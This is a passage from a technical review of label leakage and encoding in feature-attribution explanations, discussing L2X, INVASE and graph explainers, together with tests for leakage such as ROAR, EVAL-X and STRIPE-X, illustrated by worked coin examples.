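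This works only if the sets are different. If the label were x₁ + x₂ on one branch and x₁ − x₂ on the other, keeping both features would not reveal the branch. The proof also doesn't consider selectors outside this pair. By Lemma 1, a selector might do better with a code of one feature, and that feature could be the switch, used as an arbitrary symbol. Lemma 2 establishes that a selector that already keeps the leaf features gains nothing by adding the switch.

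Jethani and colleagues consider a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain from their health records. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector would select the heart images for a patient with abnormal troponin and the chest X-ray for a patient with normal troponin, but would leave out troponin for both.

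To measure how often this happens, they used three artificial datasets, S1 to S3, of the kind on which L2X and INVASE were originally tested. Each has eleven independent, normally distributed features, and the sign of feature 11 selects one of two formulas for the probability of the label. There are three formulas in all, which use features 1 and 2, features 3 to 6, and features 7 to 10, and each dataset combines a different pair. Feature 11 matters for every input, so a complete explanation would always include it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method included feature 11.

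| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 |
| S2 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
| S3 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 |

REAL-X, the alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose, included the switch every time, so the task itself was not too hard.

INVASE's explanations on S3 were almost perfect except that they often left out the switch. Each input has five relevant features, four from the formula plus the switch. INVASE missed 13.7% of the relevant features overall. It left out the switch for 62.4% of inputs, which accounts for 12.5 of those 13.7 percentage points. Only 1.1% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

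L2X's figure of 61.5% on S3 also fits the theory. L2X has no penalty per feature, only a fixed budget, which was five features on S3. The formula's features took four of those places, which left one for the switch. On S1 and S2 the budget was four, so the branch with four formula features had no place left for the switch.

Accuracy does not reliably reveal this fault. When Jethani and colleagues scored INVASE's selections with the random-subset predictor, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on S1, 2.2 on S2 and 1.8 on S3. A drop of two points would be easy to overlook on real data, where nobody knows which features are switches.

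### Is leaving out the switch a fair abbreviation?

The shorter explanation is defensible. If the selected features already imply the sign of feature 11, listing feature 11 is redundant, and people generally prefer short explanations.

Only someone who knows the rule connecting the selected features to the switch can infer the switch's value from the selection. The predictor has learned that rule from thousands of examples. A person reading a single explanation sees features 1 to 8 and cannot tell that a negative value of feature 11 would have produced a different list. In the chest pain example, a doctor who sees only the heart images has no reason to check the troponin result. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, the model would have used the wrong part of the record, and the doctor could not tell from the explanation where the error began.

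Reading many explanations helps somewhat, because it reveals two recurring lists. The reader would still have to find out which unlisted feature separates them, and the explanation method is meant to find such features.

Oosterhuis and colleagues give a condition that makes the objection easier to judge. A selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. In the tree example, if feature 11 changes from 0.5 to −0.5 while features 1 to 8 stay constant, the selection changes to features 4 to 10, although none of the values originally shown has changed. The selector that omits feature 11, the switch, therefore fails the condition. A selector that keeps feature 11 along with the features of the relevant branch satisfies it, but selects one more feature.

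The condition is strict enough to exclude some selections that most people would probably find harmless. For example, a selector that keeps the highest of several blood values fails it, because the choice reveals that the other values were lower. Leaving out a switch is a worse problem, and hard to defend as a way to keep the list short, because the switch's value determines how the model uses everything on the list.

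### Does ordinary training find the code?

The lemmas describe the best possible solutions, which gradient descent often doesn't reach, so users of these methods might hope that encoding is mostly a theoretical problem.

INVASE provides the best support for this view. According to Lemma 2, it should never select the switch, but it selected it for 38% to 47% of inputs. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation. On MNIST, where the lemma predicts a code of one pixel, INVASE selected roughly the same pixels for every digit.

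The explanations were still not good, however, even though training fell short of the optimum. INVASE left out the switch for more than half of the inputs in every dataset, so a reader would find it in some explanations and not in others, although it mattered equally in all of them. Relying on poor optimisation is also unreliable, because a better optimiser or a longer training run would make the explanations worse. Standard training was enough for L2X to find a one-pixel code on MNIST.

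Karner's experiments show that L2X also tends to produce codes in much simpler settings. Karner explained six linear regression models, each with 16 independent inputs and an output with a variance of 1. For every budget from 1 to 15 features, Karner trained ten L2X selectors from different random starting points. Because the models were so simple, Karner could also calculate explanations directly from Chen and colleagues' proposed rule for single inputs, for comparison.

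To detect a code, Karner trained new networks to predict the model's output from the mask alone, without any feature values. In a linear model, a feature can push the output up or down depending on its sign, so the mask should be useless and the prediction error should stay close to 1. The error did stay close to 1 for the directly calculated explanations. With L2X and small budgets, the mask alone predicted the output about as well as the complete explanation, so practically all the explanation's information about the output was in the choice of features.

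This strong encoding occurred in all six models as long as the budget was too small for the kept features to account for half of the output's variance. For a model with 16 equal weights, that means budgets of up to seven features. The encoding vanished when the budget exactly matched the size of a small group of features with much larger weights than the rest. Karner suspects that one selection is then so clearly the best that the selector uses it for nearly every input, which leaves no variation to carry a code.

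Six small linear models are limited evidence for a general rule. Still, the pattern is worrying because users tend to want short explanations. If it holds more widely, the risk of encoding is greatest when the budget allows too few features for their values alone to predict the output.

### Graph networks that explain themselves

Codes can also occur outside masks on images and tables. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the coefficients of a simple linear model for each input could use those coefficients to encode the label. Since 2023, researchers have found the same problem in graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

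Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, examined a popular objective for explaining graph neural networks. The objective is to find a subgraph G′ of the graph G that shares as little information as possible with G and as much as possible with the label Y, by minimising I(G, G′) − αI(G′, Y), where I is mutual information and α sets the balance. They proved that if some function of the graph contains all the information the graph has about the label, one optimal solution is a subgraph that encodes the predicted label but is otherwise unrelated to the graph, which could be just a few disconnected edges.

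Their remedy is to replace the second term with a measure of how well the explained model predicts the label from the subgraph. The explained model stays fixed, so it cannot learn a code. GNNExplainer and other well-known methods already did this, though because it was easier to compute rather than to prevent a code. The drawback is the usual problem of giving a fixed model out-of-distribution inputs.

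Self-explaining graph networks can't use this remedy because they have no separate model to explain. An extractor picks a subgraph, a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph, and the two train together. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes the shared aim of these networks as finding a concise subgraph that preserves the information about the label. This is the joint objective of L2X and INVASE, applied to graphs.

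*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart to Lemma 1 for five of these designs. Suppose every graph in the data contains the same few nodes, at least as many as there are classes. These nodes cannot help to distinguish the classes, because every graph contains them. But the extractor can assign a different one to each class, infer the class from the rest of the graph, and output the node assigned to that class. This solution is optimal when the graph fully determines the label and the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices.

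Their illustration uses graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node with no connections. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then outputs the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier is always right, and the explanation never includes a red or blue node. Swapping green and violet gives an equally good network, so the same explanation can stand for opposite labels in two networks that make identical predictions.

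*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses the term "trivial explanations" for subgraphs that merely reproduce the prediction. It proposes the modest requirement that an explanation provide some information about the classifier beyond the label it predicts. The green and violet nodes do not meet this requirement.

Azzolin and colleagues then trained three designs with their usual objectives to see whether such explanations arise without anyone planting them. On the red and blue graphs, two of them, SMGNN and DIR, reached 98.9% and 98.0% accuracy with explanations that highlighted green and violet nodes. On MNIST digits converted to graphs, SMGNN marked background pixels and still classified 86.8% of the pictures correctly. Its importance scores separated digit from background worse than chance, at 43.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On sentences labelled by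 sentiment, DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words and reached 82.5% accuracy.

A third design, GSAT, marked the digits correctly, with a separation score of 82.5 and an accuracy of 94.7%. SMGNN, which had failed on the digits, picked out emotional words in the sentences. The outcome therefore depends on both the design and the data, and the developer has little control over it.

Azzolin and colleagues tuned training to favour small explanations. For DIR, they cut the share of nodes it could keep from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs, and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. The results therefore show how these networks behave under strong pressure to keep explanations small, not how often they fail at their standard settings. This agrees with Karner's finding that L2X encodes most when its budget is small.

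Someone could also plant a code on purpose, for example to hide that a model uses a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Azzolin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the extractor for marking nodes they had chosen in advance, such as background pixels or punctuation. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, but for DIR on the digit graphs it rose from 41.8% to 94.7%, perhaps because it is easier to learn a code there than to select real evidence. A developer who compared those two versions by accuracy alone would choose the manipulated one, which marks background pixels as its explanation.

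## An exact definition of encoding

In the examples so far, a predictor does better with an explanation than the displayed values should allow. Puli and colleagues turned this observation into a definition that depends only on the explanation method and the data, not on how the method was trained.

An explanation method uses the whole input x to choose a selection v, the list of features to keep. The explanation is the pair (v, w), where w contains the values of those features. The explanation must include v because the same number means different things for different features. A heart rate of 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

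Anyone who receives the pair learns two facts. One is that the features in v have the values w, written x_v = w. The other is that the method picked v for this input. Let E_v be 1 if the method picks v and 0 if it picks anything else, and let y be the label. The explanation encodes if there is a set of pairs (v, w), occurring with positive probability, for which

y depends on E_v, given x_v = w.

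"Given x_v = w" restricts the comparison to inputs that have the same values w for the features in v. The method selects v for some of these inputs and different features for others. If the label's probabilities differ between the two groups, the selection carries information about the label that the values don't. The definition requires positive probability so that a single unusual input doesn't count as encoding.

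Puli and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two conditions both holding. The displayed values must not determine whether the method would pick v, and the label's probabilities must differ between inputs for which the method picks v and inputs for which it doesn't. An explanation that always displays the same features fails the first condition, so it never encodes. A method that uses random noise to choose between two features fails the second, because the noise is unrelated to the label.

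### A worked example with three coins

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The explanation displays a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never displays c.

Suppose the method displays a = 1. Of all inputs with a = 1, half have c = 1, and their label is 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half, the label follows b, a separate coin flip, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. Given only that a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the method displays a only when c = 1, so someone who knows this rule can infer that the probability is 0.9.

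| Available information | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the method picked a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the method picked b | 0.5 |
| The method picked a, value unknown | 0.5 |

The second and third rows differ, so the explanation encodes. The value of a has 0.12 bits of mutual information with the label, while the value and the selection together have 0.53 bits.

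Displaying c as well removes the encoding. The prediction is still right 90% of the time, but the reader can now see why the method chose a over b. Always displaying a by itself also avoids encoding, though a prediction from it is right only 70% of the time.

A test that tries to predict the label from the mask alone can miss encoding, as the last row of the table shows. In this example the mask only repeats c, and c by itself is useless for predicting the label. The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the label equals a, and the method displays a alone when a is 1 but both a and b when a is 0. The mask then reveals the label, but the explanation doesn't encode, because the displayed value of a reveals the label too.

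An earlier analysis, by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, does treat the mask's own information as the source of leakage. It splits the information that an altered image x′ carries about its class C, given a mask M, into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the features, the second is the information in the mask, and the third is a correction that is zero when the mask can be fully recovered from the image. For the three coins, the first term is 0.53 bits and the other two are zero. This breakdown attributes all the information to the features and misses the encoding, because it measures the features' information with the mask already known.

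Rong and colleagues also trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. The masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients, which has no trained selector. This shows that the shape of a mask can carry a lot of information about the class. It doesn't settle whether those explanations encode, since the pixel values may carry the same information.

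### What you can conclude from an explanation that doesn't encode

If an explanation does not encode, the label has the same probabilities given the whole explanation as it does given the displayed values alone. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get" and conclude that such an explanation contains every informative input used to produce it.

Suppose the coin example has no noise, so the label always equals the coin that c points to, and let a = 0 and b = 1. If c is 0, the explanation shows b = 1 and the label is 1. If c is 1, the explanation shows a = 0 and the label is 0. The label and the explanation differ between the two cases even though a and b are the same, and neither explanation shows the reader that the change in c is the reason.

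The conclusion about informative inputs needs a qualification, because an explanation can leave out an informative input that determined the selection and still not encode. For example, a hidden feature might be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, with a label that is 1 when the feature is 2 or 3. The method displays one of two irrelevant features, depending on whether the hidden one is odd or even. Whether it is odd has no bearing on the label, so this explanation does not encode by the definition. The definition therefore guarantees only that the choice of features adds no information about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter condition, which this explanation would fail, by allowing the selection to depend only on the selected values.

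Nor does passing the test make an explanation useful. A method that displays every patient's hair colour never encodes.

Puli and colleagues point out that the definition applies to explanations of both data and models. When explaining data, y is the recorded label, and when explaining a model, y is a label drawn from the model's predictions. The same explanation can encode one of these labels and not the other. Suppose a model ignores b and c and always outputs a. The explanation that displays a or b according to c encodes the label in the data but not the model's output, because c doesn't affect that output. It still explains the model poorly, because half the time it displays b, which the model ignores.

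### Encoding by position, by prediction and by switch

Puli and colleagues sort the known examples into three kinds and prove that their definition covers mathematical versions of each.

**By position.** One example is the selector that displays height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Among patients of the same height, those whose height it displays mostly have pneumonia, and the rest mostly have a cold. The height value is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so all the information is in which column the selector displays.

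A selector that encodes **by prediction** works out the answer from the whole input, then displays the feature that most strongly suggests that answer when read in isolation. Puli and colleagues use film reviews of two forms: "My day was terrible, but the movie was …", ending in "good" or "not great", and "The movie was …, but the day was not great", with "not great" or "terrible" in the gap. In ordinary English, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great", so a selector that reads "the movie was not great" can display "terrible" instead, even where that word describes the reviewer's day.

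Three of the four possible reviews have "terrible" as the fourth word, and two of those three are negative. If the four reviews are equally common, the word in that position gives a probability of two thirds that the review is negative. The selector displays the word only for negative reviews, so the probability is 1 when it is displayed. This kind of encoding is harder to notice than a pixel in an empty corner, because the displayed word looks like evidence.

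The coin example shows **encoding by switch**, with c as the switch input. In a picture version, the left half of an image is a colour and the right half contains two animal photographs, one above the other. If the colour is blue, the label indicates whether the upper photograph contains a dog. If it is red, the label indicates whether the lower one does. An encoding explanation displays only the relevant photograph. If both colours are equally common and so are the animals, a dog in the upper photograph gives a 75% probability that the label is "dog", but knowing that the method selected that photograph makes it certain. An explanation that also displayed the colour would not encode.

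Puli and colleagues checked that all three kinds meet the two conditions, using the coin example with two irrelevant coins added. A decision tree given the displayed value was only 51% to 61% accurate at predicting whether the method would pick that coin, so the values did not determine the selection. The label's probabilities also differed between the two groups, and the gap was more than four times as large for encoding by position as for the other two kinds, because position alone can indicate the label. In this data, position moves the probability of the label being 1 between 0.9 and 0.1, while the switch moves it only between 0.9 and 0.5 for a displayed 1.

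Every kind of encoding can occur without a trained selector. Some networks compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and people often read these weights as explanations. Puli and colleagues constructed a small attention network that predicts as well as possible on data with a switch. Its highest weight falls on the first or the second input, depending on the third. An explanation that reports the input with the highest weight is therefore encoding, even though the network was built only to predict.

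### Label leakage

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a related fault called label leakage. It affects class-dependent methods, which compute separate scores for each class, so the user has to choose which class to explain. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, all work this way. Researchers evaluating these methods often choose the true label, which gives the explanation information that may not be in the input.

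Their first lemma is that such an explanation can predict the label better than the complete input does. In the proof's example, one feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the other is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with a probability equal to their average. The method displays the random number if it supports the true label, and the constant otherwise. Suppose the random number is 0.2 and the label is 1. The full input gives that label a probability of 0.35, but the method hides the 0.2 and displays the constant, which gives 0.5. If the number is 0.8, the method displays it and the probability is 0.65, as with the full input. The explanation never predicts the label worse than the full input does, and sometimes predicts it better.

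Encoding cannot raise the average log-probability of the label above its value for the full input. Jethani and colleagues prove this in their second lemma for selectors that see only the input, which can pass on at most the information in that input. Unlike label leakage, which adds information from outside the input, encoding moves information from hidden features into the selection.

Naming the model's predicted class instead of the true one stops this leak, because the prediction is computed from the input. The third lemma shows that the explanation can still exaggerate. Its example has three classes and two yes-or-no features. The first feature is 1 for 80% of inputs, and the second is 1 for 50%. Class 1 is certain when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and has a 50% probability otherwise. The method displays the first feature when it is 1, and the second feature otherwise.

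For an input of (1, 1), the displayed feature alone gives class 1 a probability of 75%, and for (0, 0) it gives 90%. The true probability is 50% in both cases, which together make up half of all inputs.

An explanation of a medical record could mislead in the same way. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge summary that implies a 55% chance of readmission and contains the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" might make the chance look like 80%. Similarly, the model was more confident on the hospital record cells that Extrmask kept than on the full record.

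As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose scoring features by how well they preserve the label's whole probability distribution, including the probabilities of the classes the model did not predict. They call such methods distribution-aware. Their own two methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, compute Shapley values in which a set of features has a higher value when the distribution predicted from it is closer to the one predicted from the full input. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a patient with a 52% risk of death, the highlighted notes should then include evidence on both sides.

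They compared ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. When the class-dependent methods received the true label, many did better with a subset of features than with the full input on all three datasets. Errors in the scoring network could have contributed. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL indicate roughly how much, since in theory they cannot do better than the full input. Each did slightly better on one dataset, but by a smaller margin than the class-dependent methods, so label leakage is probably the main cause.

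The advantage was much less clear when the class-dependent methods received only the predicted class. The table gives each group's best score, measured as the average log-probability of the true label as the share of displayed features grows from none to all. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best method using the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
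| Heart recordings | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME, −0.614 |

The confidence intervals of the two leading methods overlap on every dataset except the retinal photographs, where REAL-X came second to last. Jethani and colleagues suggest that the existing distribution-aware methods fall short because they do not optimise the score directly. They also see a legitimate use for class-dependent methods when the class of interest is the same for every input, for example when asking which parts of a molecule make it likely to inhibit a bacterium.

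Keeping the label away from the explanation method doesn't prevent encoding. The method in the coin example never sees the label.

### Unfamiliar inputs and bad models

A model's odd behaviour on altered inputs can also look like encoding. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) warns that replacing pixels with a constant or random values can make a model give arbitrary outputs.

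The ImageNet experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how this problem differs from encoding. They removed pixels at random, so the choice of pixels could not carry information about the class, but the original classifier still failed on almost every picture. The failure was specific to that classifier, and retraining fixed most of it. Encoding, by contrast, is a property of the selections and the data, and retraining makes it worse because the new predictor can learn the code.

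An explanation may also look absurd because the model is bad. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, a mask that marks the snow is correct. Puli and colleagues mention that feature attributions showed that models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays can rely on signals unrelated to the patient's body.

The definition suggests how to tell encoding from a model's reliance on an unexpected feature. Suppose an explanation marks a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. If the stamp predicts the model's output equally well in images where the method did not mark it, the model probably relies on the stamp or on something that goes with it. If the corner predicts the output only when the method marks it, the explanation encodes.

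### The missing condition for fillers

Puli and colleagues assume that every removed feature gets the same marker, so their definition covers leakage through the selection but not through learned fillers. If the explanation in the coin example always displays a, the selection never varies, so there is no encoding under their definition. But suppose a perturbation network with access to all three coins puts the likelier label in b's place. A predictor that uses this filler is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, while the explanation still attributes the prediction to a alone.

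A matching condition for fillers follows from a short calculation. Divide the input into the kept values x_v and the removed values x_r, and call the filler z. The perturbation network may use the input but not the label, so z adds nothing for someone who already knows the whole input:

p(y | x_v, x_r, z) = p(y | x_v, x_r)

A predictor that receives only x_v and z has to average over the removed values it cannot see, weighting each possibility by p(x_r | x_v, z). If z is independent of x_r given x_v, these weights are simply p(x_r | x_v), and the result is

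p(y | x_v, z) = Σ p(y | x_v, x_r) · p(x_r | x_v) = p(y | x_v)

where the sum runs over all possible removed values. The filler then adds nothing to the kept values. **Given the kept values, the filler must be independent of the removed ones.** When the selection varies from input to input, the same must hold among inputs that share a selection. The filler then adds nothing to the values and the selection together, and if the explanation also doesn't encode, the selection adds nothing to the values.

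This is slightly stricter than necessary. A filler could safely reflect a removed value that is irrelevant to the label, but a developer could allow this only by knowing in advance which values are irrelevant.

Zeros, fixed averages and random draws from other records all satisfy the condition. So does Rong and colleagues' filler, which estimates each removed pixel from the remaining ones and adds a little noise. A blurred copy of the original does not satisfy it, because the blur averages in the removed pixels.

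A network that receives the whole input, like Extrmask's, may also fail to satisfy the condition. Enguehard's penalty limits the size of the fillers, but small fillers can still depend on the removed values. Giving the network only the mask, the kept values and random noise would guarantee that the condition holds.

Ellinson and colleagues propose drawing the fillers from the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. This protects against leakage through the fillers because the draws are independent of the removed values. Ellinson and colleagues give a different reason: the altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals, so the predictor cannot distinguish genuine features from fillers and leakage is impossible. But matching the distribution is not sufficient, because a network that copies its input also produces altered inputs with the same distribution, and it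 leaks everything.

Even these draws do not fully protect against a selector that has access to the whole input. In the original coin example, where the method keeps a or b according to c, a fresh toss replaces each removed coin. The predictor receives three ordinary coins, with no indication of whether the first or the second is genuine. If those two agree, the label matches them with probability 0.9, and if they differ, the predictor is right half the time. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the most that the kept value alone allows. But the three coins still carry 0.27 bits about the label, compared with 0.12 for the kept value, because the selector always leaves the relevant coin in place.

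In practice, Ellinson and colleagues draw each filler from the overall distribution of its feature, because the conditional distribution is hard to model. These draws are also independent of the removed values. But if the features are correlated, the draws can produce implausible combinations. A predictor could learn to recognise the replaced features from these combinations, and so recover the selection.

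Their theoretical guarantee is also limited to masks of zeros and ones, but their method uses graded masks. With a mask value of 0.01 and a filler of zero, the predictor receives a hundredth of the original value and can learn to multiply it by 100. Random fillers add noise to this trace but do not remove it. Neither the definition of encoding nor the condition for fillers applies directly to graded masks, which do not divide the input into kept and removed values.

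## Tests that look for leakage

To test an explanation for leakage, one can predict the label from the selected features alone, using a predictor that can handle missing features and was not trained on the same selector's output. A predictor trained on that output may have learned a code in which the choice of features signals the label, as L2X's predictor did, so its high accuracy would not show that the explanation is good. The explained model cannot have learned such a code, but it predicts poorly when features are missing.

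### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They ranked the pixels of every image by importance and replaced the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour. They altered both the training and test images, then trained new networks from scratch. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model being explained.

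Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining corrects with a small artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On photographs, the basic attribution methods they tested were no better than a random ranking. One known weakness of retraining is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is removed.

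*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests, along with keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked features and removes the rest. Both control for unfamiliar inputs. But Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained network learns from masks produced by the method under test, so it can learn a code as a co-trained predictor does. Under keep-and-retrain, L2X's single pixels should score about 96% again.

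ROAR can also give an encoding explanation the best possible score when the retrained network learns no code. In the coin example from Puli and colleagues, the encoding explanation displays only the coin, a or b, that c selects. Removing that coin leaves c and the irrelevant coin, which carry no information about the label, so a retrained network predicts no better than chance. An explanation that also displays c gets the same score, so ROAR does not distinguish between them.

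### FRESH and its two descriptions

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, a way to build text classifiers that come with an explanation. One network learns to classify the full text, and its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score. A rule then extracts the highest-scoring words or passage. A second network trains on these extracts and classifies new texts from their extracts alone, so the extract necessarily contains everything the second network used. On film reviews, extracts with 30% of the text gave an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text.

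Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a test that predicts the label from what remains after removing the explanation, and they prove that the encoding explanation of the coins gets the best possible score in that version. The original procedure instead gives the second network the explanation itself. The encoding explanation still gets the best possible score, because the network would receive the value of the displayed coin, which matches the label 90% of the time, and no prediction from the full input can be more accurate than that.

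Training the networks separately removes one cause of codes, because the first network gets no feedback from the second and so isn't rewarded for developing one. Its choice of words can still depend on something the extract doesn't show, such as a switch input that changes its attention. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't easy to explain why their method selected a particular extract.

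They also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the extracts. This was meant to check whether the extracts made sense to readers, but it also tests for leakage, because a person who has never studied the selector cannot know its code. People were right 92% of the time with passages from FRESH, so the second network's high score probably didn't depend on a code. However, film reviews are an easy case, since people were right 84% of the time with random passages. On MultiRC, a harder dataset of questions about short texts, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages, 65% with random ones and 87% with passages that other people had chosen.

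### A predictor trained on random subsets

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, takes the masks for training from coin tosses instead of from the selector. It trains a predictor q to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, r)), where each r_j is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise

Here r is the random mask, and m(x, r) replaces every feature with r_j = 0 with a marker that never occurs in the data. The mask is drawn independently of the input, so during training it carries no information about the label, and the predictor can't learn to infer the label from it.

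The same independence explains what the predictor learns. With D features there are 2^D equally likely masks, so the objective is an average of 2^D objectives, one for each subset of features. Each is largest when the prediction equals the true probability of the label given the values in that subset. A flexible enough network can maximize them all at once, because the markers show which subset it has received. An explanation's EVAL-X score is then the average of log p(y | x_v), where x_v are the displayed values.

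Real networks fall short of this optimum. To measure by how much, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the eleven features in their datasets. They compared these models with EVAL-X on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X underestimated the AUROC of all four methods they tested, by at most 0.027. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, except that L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset.

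An image has too many subsets of pixels to train a model for each one, and hiding each pixel by a fair coin flip is a poor alternative because it almost never leaves only a few pixels visible. In its feature selection experiments, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) instead draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each training example and hides each feature with that probability. It also adds examples with all or none of the features hidden. Apart from these extremes, every number of visible features is equally likely, so an MNIST predictor trained this way would receive a single pixel in roughly one example out of a thousand.

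### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for such tests. A test **weakly detects** encoding if every explanation with the best possible score is free of encoding. It **strongly detects** encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. ROAR and FRESH fail both standards, because an encoding explanation can tie for the best score.

EVAL-X is a weak detector. An explanation falls short of the best possible EVAL-X score by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction from the full input and the prediction from the displayed values. This gap is zero only if the displayed values predict the label as well as the full input does. In that case, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and neither does the selection, because it depends only on the input.

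Weak detection is of limited use because people want short explanations, which often can't reach the best score. When a length limit rules out that score, an encoding explanation can rank first, as the table shows for the coins. The ROAR column gives a retrained predictor's average loss on the remaining coins, where 0.69 means the predictor is guessing. Higher is better in the ROAR, EVAL-X and STRIPE-X columns. All figures use natural logarithms, so information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

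| Displayed coins | ROAR | EVAL-X | Information in the selection | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant coin and c | 0.69 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant coin only (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 0.51 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

When an explanation can display only one coin, the encoding explanation has the highest EVAL-X score. The EVAL-X predictor doesn't use the selector's rule, so it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches the displayed coin. The label matches 90% of the time for the encoding explanation, which gives a score of 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. It matches 70% of the time for the explanation that always displays a, which gives 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. EVAL-X removes the extra confidence that comes from using the rule, but the encoding explanation still benefits from displaying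 a coin that usually matches the label.

Accuracy is a worse measure than log-probability here, because the encoding explanation and the complete one both allow 90% accuracy. Puli and colleagues found in simulations that several encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. More generally, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that such scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations.

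### Subtracting the information in the selection

STRIPE-X, from Puli and colleagues, adds a penalty to EVAL-X that comes straight from the definition of encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · average of I(E_v; y | x_v = w)

As before, E_v records whether the method picks the features v, and w is their displayed values, so the mutual information I measures how much the choice of v reveals about the label beyond w. The average runs over the explanations the method produces, and it is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20 in all their experiments.

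For the coins, take the inputs with a = 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the method picked a, 0.5 if it picked b, and 0.7 overall. Writing H(p) for the entropy (the uncertainty) of a yes-or-no label with probability p, the information is

H(0.7) − ½H(0.9) − ½H(0.5) ≈ 0.61 − 0.16 − 0.35 = 0.10 nats

Multiplying by 20 gives a penalty of about 2.04, which lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to −2.48, far below every other score in the table.

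The proof of strong detection uses a lower bound on the score of any non-encoding explanation. The bound is −H(y), the score of a predictor that ignores the input and always predicts the overall label frequencies (−0.69 for an evenly split yes-or-no label). A non-encoding explanation can't score lower than this, because its displayed values can't make the prediction worse and its penalty is zero. An encoding explanation has a positive information term, so a large enough weight on that term pushes its score below the bound. A STRIPE-X score below −H(y) is therefore a sign of encoding.

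The less a method encodes, the larger the weight must be, so no single weight works for every comparison, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a method displays the relevant coin and c for a random 70% of inputs, and only the relevant coin for the rest. This method encodes, but with a weight of 20 it scores −0.48, above the −0.61 for always displaying a. That ranking may well be sensible, since the method usually displays everything relevant, but it shows that a score above the floor doesn't prove an explanation is free of encoding.

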